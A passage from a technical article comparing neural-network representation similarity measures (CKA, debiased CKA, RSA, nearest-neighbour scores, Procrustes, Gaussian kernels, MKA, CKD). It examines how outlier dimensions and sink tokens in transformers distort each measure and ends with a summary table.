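With ten copies, CKA is 0.20, and it approaches 0 as M grows. Standardization can't help, because every dimension already has the same variance.

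The paper's remedy, canonicalization, is to merge duplicate features, discard those the function does not need, and set the scale of the rest by one of two fixed rules. We can then compute RSA or CKA as usual.

The simpler rule divides each feature's list of activations by its Euclidean length, which gives every feature equal weight before centring. This resembles standardization, except that the length depends on the mean as well as the variance. When we centre the features for CKA, one with original mean m and variance v has variance proportional to v/(v + m²). A feature with a mean of 180 and a variance of 1000 would get only 3% of the weight it would have with a mean of zero. Standardization would give it full weight with either mean.

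The other rule takes account of how strongly the network uses each feature. It applies to ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. We can multiply such a unit's activations h by α and divide its output weights r by α without changing the function. The rule chooses the α that minimizes

α²‖h‖² + ‖r‖²/α²

The minimum is at α² = ‖r‖/‖h‖, where the feature's contribution to the Gram matrix is proportional to ‖h‖‖r‖. If one network's activations are 32 times as large as another's and its output weights are 1/32 as large, this product is the same for both. The rule would therefore correct a low score caused only by that difference in scale, while still giving more weight to features with a larger effect on the output.

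Neither rule is ready to use on layer similarity maps of transformers. *Contravariance Theory* derives meaningful individual axes for the units inside a transformer's feed-forward blocks, but not for the residual stream, the running sum that passes from layer to layer. Most of the maps discussed earlier compare activations from that stream. The paper also does not test whether canonicalization reduces disagreements between measures in practice, leaving that to future work.

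### Does the model need its outliers?

One objection to all these repairs is that they reduce the influence of dimensions that may be important to the model. The evidence of their importance is mixed. Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling two outlier dimensions raised RoBERTa's prediction loss from 1.99 to 7.85, but Timkey and van Schijndel saw almost no effect in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

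The experiments used different models and different interventions. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the dimensions in every layer, so the damage could build up, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel changed one dimension in one layer at a time. An outlier may be essential to the computation in earlier layers but have little effect by the last one.

A similarity score need not depend almost entirely on one dimension, even if the model needs that dimension. For example, LLaMA2-13B needs its massive activations, but they act as constants. When we don't know what an outlier dimension does, standardizing is more cautious than removing it, because standardizing keeps the dimension and gives it the same weight as any other.

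## Do debiased, rank-based or other measures repair the scores?

Debiased CKA corrects the error that comes from having few inputs relative to dimensions, but it does not reduce the influence of an outlier dimension. Rank-based scores may reduce it, depending on what we rank. Procrustes distance and related measures reduce it considerably, but with few inputs they overestimate similarity even more than ordinary CKA does.

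### What debiasing corrects

The diagonal of a Gram matrix compares each input with itself. These entries are squared lengths, so they are positive in both layers and add to CKA's numerator even when the layers are unrelated. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 dimensions with unrelated random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 dimensions. The formula for unrelated layers in the section on comparisons between models gives an ordinary CKA that rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. Ordinary CKA would approach 1 if both matrices had far more dimensions than inputs. Debiased CKA stayed near zero in all of the paper's comparisons between these matrices.

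The debiased version starts from the uncentred Gram matrices and sets their diagonals to zero, which gives K̃ and L̃. It then replaces ⟨K, L⟩ with

H(K, L) = [ ⟨K̃, L̃⟩ − 2·1ᵀK̃L̃1/(n − 2) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) ] / (n(n − 3))

where 1 is a column of ones. The last two terms in the brackets do the centring. Dividing H(K, L) by √(H(K, K)·H(L, L)) gives debiased CKA. The score can be slightly negative, and it needs at least four inputs because of the factor n − 3.

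Murphy and colleagues also compared two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at photographs. As a control, they shuffled the recordings so that each photograph was paired with the response to a different one. Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer in both networks whether or not they shuffled the recordings. With brain scans, the correct pairing scored only slightly higher than the shuffled one, and with magnetic recordings the two scores were equal. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly paired scans. It showed no similarity for the magnetic recordings.

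Brain recordings have a second sampling problem, because electrodes reach only a fraction of the neurons in a region. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that debiased CKA is then too low. On average, the true score is multiplied by about

1 / √( (1 + (P − 1)/p)(1 + (Q − 1)/q) )

where p and q are the numbers of sampled neurons, and P and Q are the participation ratios of the full populations. If both populations have a participation ratio of 300 and we sample 200 neurons from each, two perfectly aligned populations score only 0.40. More inputs don't help. Chun and colleagues' estimator corrects this by also skipping terms that compare a neuron with itself.

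A transformer's activation matrix contains every dimension of the layer, so this second correction matters mainly for comparisons with brains. The formula also assumes that every neuron has the same variance, an assumption that outlier dimensions violate.

### Debiased CKA with outliers

Debiasing brings the score closer to its population value, but in our 768-dimension example the population values are misleading. They are 0.999 for layers that share only the outlier and 0.06 for layers that differ only in the outlier's scale. With 1,000 inputs, debiasing would lower the second score from about 0.08 to 0.06, further from the 1 we would want.

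Nguyen and colleagues used the debiased estimator on batches of 256 images, and the block structure caused by dominant images still appeared.

Debiasing is still useful after standardization. Standardized layers that share only the outlier still have a score of about 0.43 because of chance correlations, and debiasing would remove it.

Debiasing can, however, remove most of the distortion caused by a single outlying input, because the input's huge squared length lies on the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which the debiased estimator discards. In the 128-token example, one sink token is about 35 times as long as the others. If two layers share only the sink, ordinary CKA is 0.999, but debiased CKA is close to 0. If the other 127 tokens match and only one layer contains the sink, debiasing raises the score from 0.06 to about 0.97. This assumes that the ordinary tokens don't vary unusually much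 along the sink's direction.

The protection disappears once there are two similar outliers. If we add a second 128-token text, the inner product between the two sinks is an off-diagonal entry of about 2.2 million. Two layers that share only the sinks then have a debiased CKA of 0.998. The dominant images also come in groups of similar inputs, which explains why debiasing did not remove the block structure. Even a single text can contain two sinks, and in LLaMA2-7B it often does.

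### Ranking the coordinates of each vector

Ranks can replace the coordinates within each activation vector, the entries of the dissimilarity matrix, or the distances from each input to its neighbours. These choices protect against different outliers.

We rank the coordinates within each vector before computing any distances. In a vector with 768 coordinates, the smallest value becomes 1 and the largest becomes 768, however extreme they were. An outlier dimension that switches between the lowest and highest ranks has at most about three times the variance of a dimension whose ranks are spread evenly.

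Ranking the values within each vector nearly repairs both scores in the 768-dimension example. CKA falls from 0.999 to about 0.01 when the layers share only the outlier, and rises from 0.06 to about 0.99 when they differ only in its scale. Ranking also limits the influence of an outlying input, because every vector then contains the same ranks and so has the same length. The best evidence that it works on real transformers comes from Timkey and van Schijndel's word-similarity tests, where it improved the results for every layer of every model.

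Ranking coordinates has the same weakness as standardization when the dominant direction is spread over many dimensions, because each coordinate is then only moderately large and ranking preserves the pattern across them. As with clipping, we should subtract each dimension's mean first. Otherwise, a dimension with a large mean would get the top rank for every input.

### Ranking the distances

Spearman RSA ranks the entries of the dissimilarity matrix after the distances have been computed, so an outlier dimension has already affected every entry. This is why two layers that share only our outlier still score 0.98.

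An outlying input affects far fewer entries. In the 128-token example, only 127 of the 8,128 distances involve the sink. If two layers share only the sink, Pearson RSA on squared distances is above 0.999, but Spearman RSA is about 0.05 because the sink's distances fill only the top 1.6% of the ranks. If the other tokens match but only one layer has the sink, Spearman RSA is about 0.97. Adding more texts hardly changes these figures, since the proportion of distances involving a sink stays nearly the same. Spearman RSA therefore protects against sink tokens better than debiased CKA does.

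### Nearest neighbours

The mutual nearest-neighbour score depends only on which inputs are closest to each input, not on how far away they are. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) used this score with ten neighbours, corrected for chance overlap, to check a comparison of language models based on debiased CKA. Both measures ranked the model families in the same order across depths and model sizes. This makes it less likely that the order depended on distant pairs of inputs but doesn't rule out an effect from outlier dimensions.

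Neighbours still depend on distances or similarities that an outlier dimension can dominate. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025), for example, finds them by cosine similarity. How much the outlier matters depends on its size and on the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs in the 768-dimension example, many inputs lie close together on the outlier, so the other dimensions often decide which of them are nearest. By a rough calculation with Euclidean distance and ten neighbours:

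| What the two layers share | CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.01 |
| Only the outlier | 0.999 | about 0.1 |
| Everything except the outlier's scale | 0.06 | about 0.2 |

The neighbour score largely avoids the false similarity but is much less effective against the false difference. The layers' overlap is 0.2, far below the perfect score they would get if their outliers had the same scale. A large enough outlier can also inflate the neighbour score. If the outlier's variance were 100,000, two layers that shared only the outlier would have an overlap above 0.5.

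When one input is an outlier, neighbour scores can depend heavily on how similarity is measured. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) made one input extremely large and computed neighbour scores using either raw inner products or Euclidean distance. The scores fell to near zero with inner products but remained stable with Euclidean distance. An enormous vector has a large positive inner product with every vector on its side of the origin, so it can displace the true neighbours of a large share of the inputs. Under Euclidean distance, the same vector is far from all the others. Cosine similarity also avoids this particular problem because it ignores vector length.

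The same contrast appeared for CKNNA, a version of CKA restricted to near neighbours. *CHORD* (2026), a study of hallucinations in language models, explains that CKNNA is the same as ordinary CKA when the neighbourhood includes all the inputs, and closely resembles the mutual nearest-neighbour score when the neighbourhood is small.

### Measures that depend linearly on variance

Another approach is to keep the variances but stop squaring them. Normalized Bures Similarity (NBS) does this by adding up the singular values of the covariance table YᵀX:

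NBS(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

Here ‖·‖∗ is the sum of the singular values, while CKA's numerator is the sum of their squares. For the toy layers from the first section, the singular values add up to √13 and the denominator is 4, so NBS is 0.90 and CKA is 0.70.

NBS is also the cosine similarity between two layers after we rotate one to match the other as closely as possible. Its arccosine is therefore an angle, called the angular Procrustes distance. Cloos and colleagues convert this distance into a score from 0 to 1:

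angular Procrustes score = 1 − (2/π)·arccos(NBS)

The experiment with monkey recordings described earlier also tested NBS. Replacing a principal component with noise should lower NBS by the component's share of the total variance, whereas CKA falls by its share of the summed squared variances. The measured NBS scores closely followed this prediction. The angular Procrustes score responded more strongly than NBS to the loss of small components, because the arccosine is very steep near 1.

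An outlier dimension therefore contributes to NBS in proportion to its share of the total variance. Among 767 dimensions of variance 1, it needs a variance of 767 to outweigh the others, compared with only 28 for CKA. The population values for our example, with an outlier of variance 1000, are:

| What the two layers share | CKA | NBS | Angular Procrustes score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the outlier | 0.999 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
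| Everything except the outlier's scale | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Everything except the outlier | 0.0008 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

All the extreme scores move towards the middle. They are still wrong, but a reader would be much less likely to mistake one shared dimension for a nearly identical representation. The improvement is smaller when an outlier holds most of the variance. In the 128-token example, the sink holds 90% of the variance, so two layers that share only the sink would still have an NBS of at least 0.9.

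Cloos and colleagues also adjusted artificial data to reach chosen combinations of scores with one set of recordings. A high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but data with a high CKA could have a much lower angular Procrustes score. No single threshold for a good score worked for all recordings, since an angular Procrustes score of 0.5 could be enough to reproduce the task information in one set, while another required more than 0.8.

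Linear weighting increases the sampling bias. Chance covariances are small, and CKA makes them smaller still by squaring them, but NBS adds them up unsquared. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers of 767 equal-variance dimensions would have an NBS of about 0.7 and an ordinary CKA of 0.43. The same bias would raise NBS in the table's top row from 0.57 to roughly 0.85, undoing much of the improvement.

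Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) proved in *Centered Kernel Distance* that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an exactly unbiased estimator. Debiased CKA comes close because we can estimate its numerator and the two terms under the square root in its denominator without bias, though not the ratio itself. For Procrustes measures, we can limit the bias by using many more inputs than dimensions, or account for it by comparing the score with scores from shuffled inputs.

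### Gaussian kernels

CKA can use other similarities in place of inner products. The most common alternative is the Gaussian, or radial basis function, kernel:

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp( −‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ² )

The bandwidth σ determines how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar. Researchers usually set it to a multiple of the median distance between inputs.

Gaussian CKA approaches linear CKA as its bandwidth σ becomes very large. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (2026) relates this to the data's eccentricity, the largest distance between two inputs divided by the median distance. The two versions nearly agree once σ, measured in median distances, is well above the eccentricity. In the 128-token example, the sink gives the data an eccentricity of about 24, so a bandwidth of one median distance is far from the linear case. At that bandwidth,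 the kernel similarity between the sink and every other token is effectively zero, and moving the sink further away makes no difference.

That limits the effect of a single outlying input, but not of a large group. Davari and colleagues moved one of two cubes of points away from the other and found that Gaussian CKA dropped below 0.2, as linear CKA did. Of the bandwidths they tested, only 0.2 times the median distance resisted the shift, and they considered it less informative because it captures only very local relationships.

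Two points at the median distance have a kernel similarity of exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004. In a 1,000-dimensional cube, nearly all distances are close to the median, so the table of similarities has ones on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere. Any two layers with such tables would get an ordinary CKA near 1. The apparent robustness is therefore probably an extreme case of the bias that debiasing removes.

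Nguyen and colleagues compared linear, cosine and Gaussian kernels in image networks, using bandwidths from 0.2 to 10 times the median distance. All the kernels were sensitive to dominant images, but in different ways:

- With the linear kernel, similarities between the dominant images outweighed everything else and produced the strongest blocks.
- With the cosine kernel, which ignores vector length, the dominant images were similar to each other and the remaining images were similar to each other, but the two groups were dissimilar.
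- With the Gaussian kernel, the dominant images were dissimilar to all other images, including other dominant ones. These images lie in similar directions but have very different lengths, so they are far apart.

In a small network without block structure, the choice of kernel made little visible difference to the layer similarity map. In large networks, the maps differed greatly between kernels until Nguyen and colleagues removed the dominant images, which eliminated the blocks for every kernel. A large difference between kernels' maps is therefore a useful sign that outlying inputs are affecting a map.

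A Gaussian kernel does little to reduce the effect of an outlier dimension at the usual bandwidths. In the 768-dimension example, the outlier causes nearly all the variation in distance, and therefore in the kernel values, which depend only on distance. With a bandwidth of one median distance, two layers that share only the outlier would still score above 0.99.

### Two newer alternatives

*Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) introduces MKA, a kernel measure that keeps only each input's k nearest neighbours and gives closer ones more weight. It chooses a separate bandwidth for each input so that every row of weights has the same total, which stops a single outlying input from dominating.

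In Islam and colleagues' version of the test with two separated groups of points, MKA stayed high and stable as the groups moved apart, while CKA with a Gaussian kernel fell. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the block structure was weaker throughout the network when measured with MKA, and it disappeared from the later layers. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that a minority of images causes the blocks. Islam and colleagues did not test outlier dimensions, and MKA would still be vulnerable to them because it uses distances to choose the neighbours.

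Xiong and colleagues studied the centred kernel distance, which measures the difference between two Gram matrices instead of the angle between them:

CKD² = ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨L, L⟩ − 2⟨K, L⟩

The matrices are centred and scaled by the numbers of inputs and neurons. Unlike CKA, this squared distance has an unbiased estimator, even when we sample both inputs and neurons. Xiong and colleagues proved that the estimator's error need not grow with the complexity of the inputs, and they recommend sampling about as many neurons as inputs.

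If two layers share an identical outlier, its contribution to CKD cancels out, so it can't hide differences in the other dimensions. But the cancellation requires almost equal scales. Leaving out the scaling by the number of neurons, the 767 unrelated dimensions in our example contribute 1,534 to the squared distance. An outlier with variance 1000 in one layer and 1100 in the other would contribute 100², or 10,000, even if its values in the two layers correlated perfectly.

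CKD is not normalized, so it also changes when a whole layer is multiplied by a constant. This makes layers whose activations grow with depth hard to compare. The bound on its error depends on the fourth power of the activations, so massive activations could make the bound too loose to be useful. Xiong and colleagues do not present CKD as better than CKA and recommend using several measures together.

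### How the measures rank on language models

*ReSi* compares 24 measures using models whose similarities should follow a known pattern. For language, it uses BERT, ALBERT and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, each fine-tuned to classify text. In one test, some models learn from correct labels and others from random ones, and a good measure should give higher similarity scores within each group than between groups.

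Linear CKA came first by median rank over all the language tests. Distance correlation, a relative of CKA that uses unsquared distances, was second. RSA was fifth, orthogonal Procrustes was seventh, and Jaccard similarity, which measures the overlap between nearest neighbours, was twelfth. The order differed in other fields. For vision models, Jaccard was first and CKA was eighth.

The results for BERT on a sentiment task show how little the overall ranking settles:

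| Test | CKA | RSA | Procrustes | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks differences in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.23 | −0.14 | 0.17 |
| Tracks differences in output probabilities | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Separates models trained on random labels | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Separates models that rely on shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Separates models trained on altered text | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
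| Tracks the distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Higher is better in every row. Rows beginning with "Tracks" show rank correlations, and the others show how well the measure separates the groups, where 1 is perfect. Of the four measures, CKA was the best at detecting random labels and the worst at detecting shortcuts.

Islam and colleagues ran the same tests on BERT and ALBERT with a different language dataset and added their own measure, MKA. CKA again clearly performed best on language, but MKA performed best on vision.

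CKA could do well on these tests even if outliers distort its scores. The tests check whether a measure ranks pairs of models correctly, not whether a score of 0.95 means that two models are as similar as it suggests. An outlier that all the models share could raise every score without changing the ranking. Most of the tests also compare final-layer activations with one row per text, so sink tokens and ordinary tokens are not rows of the same matrix. The benchmark did not vary how the activations were prepared, and its discussion cites Timkey and van Schijndel's work as a reason to do so.

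One comparison suggests that preprocessing the layers affects a measure's benchmark score. Two versions of Procrustes distance differ only in whether they first scale each layer to the same overall size. In the random-label test on BERT, the version without scaling scored 0.86 and the version with scaling scored 0.49.

### Which measure handles which fault?

The table shows how each measure responds to a small number of inputs, an outlier dimension that varies over all inputs, and an outlying input such as a sink token. The entries for outliers come mainly from the calculations above. "Dominated" means the outlier can determine the score almost by itself.

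| Measure | Few inputs, many dimensions | Outlier dimension | Outlying input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Inflated | Dominated | Dominated |
| Debiased CKA | Corrected | Dominated | Limited if there is only one, dominated by similar groups |
| CKA on ranked coordinates | Inflated unless debiased | Limited if it lies along few dimensions | Limited |
| Spearman RSA, Euclidean distance | Not inflated for unrelated layers | Dominated | Limited |
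| Mutual nearest neighbours | Small, known chance level | Less inflated, still too low when scales differ | Limited, except with raw inner products |
| NBS and Procrustes | Inflated more than CKA | Weakened to its share of the variance | Weakened to its share of the variance |
| Gaussian CKA, median bandwidth | Inflated unless debiased | Dominated | Limited if there is only one, sensitive to large groups |
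| MKA | Little affected in synthetic tests | Untested, but neighbours depend on distance | Limited |
| CKD | Corrected | Cancels if identical, otherwise dominated | Limited if there is only one, dominated by similar groups with different scales |
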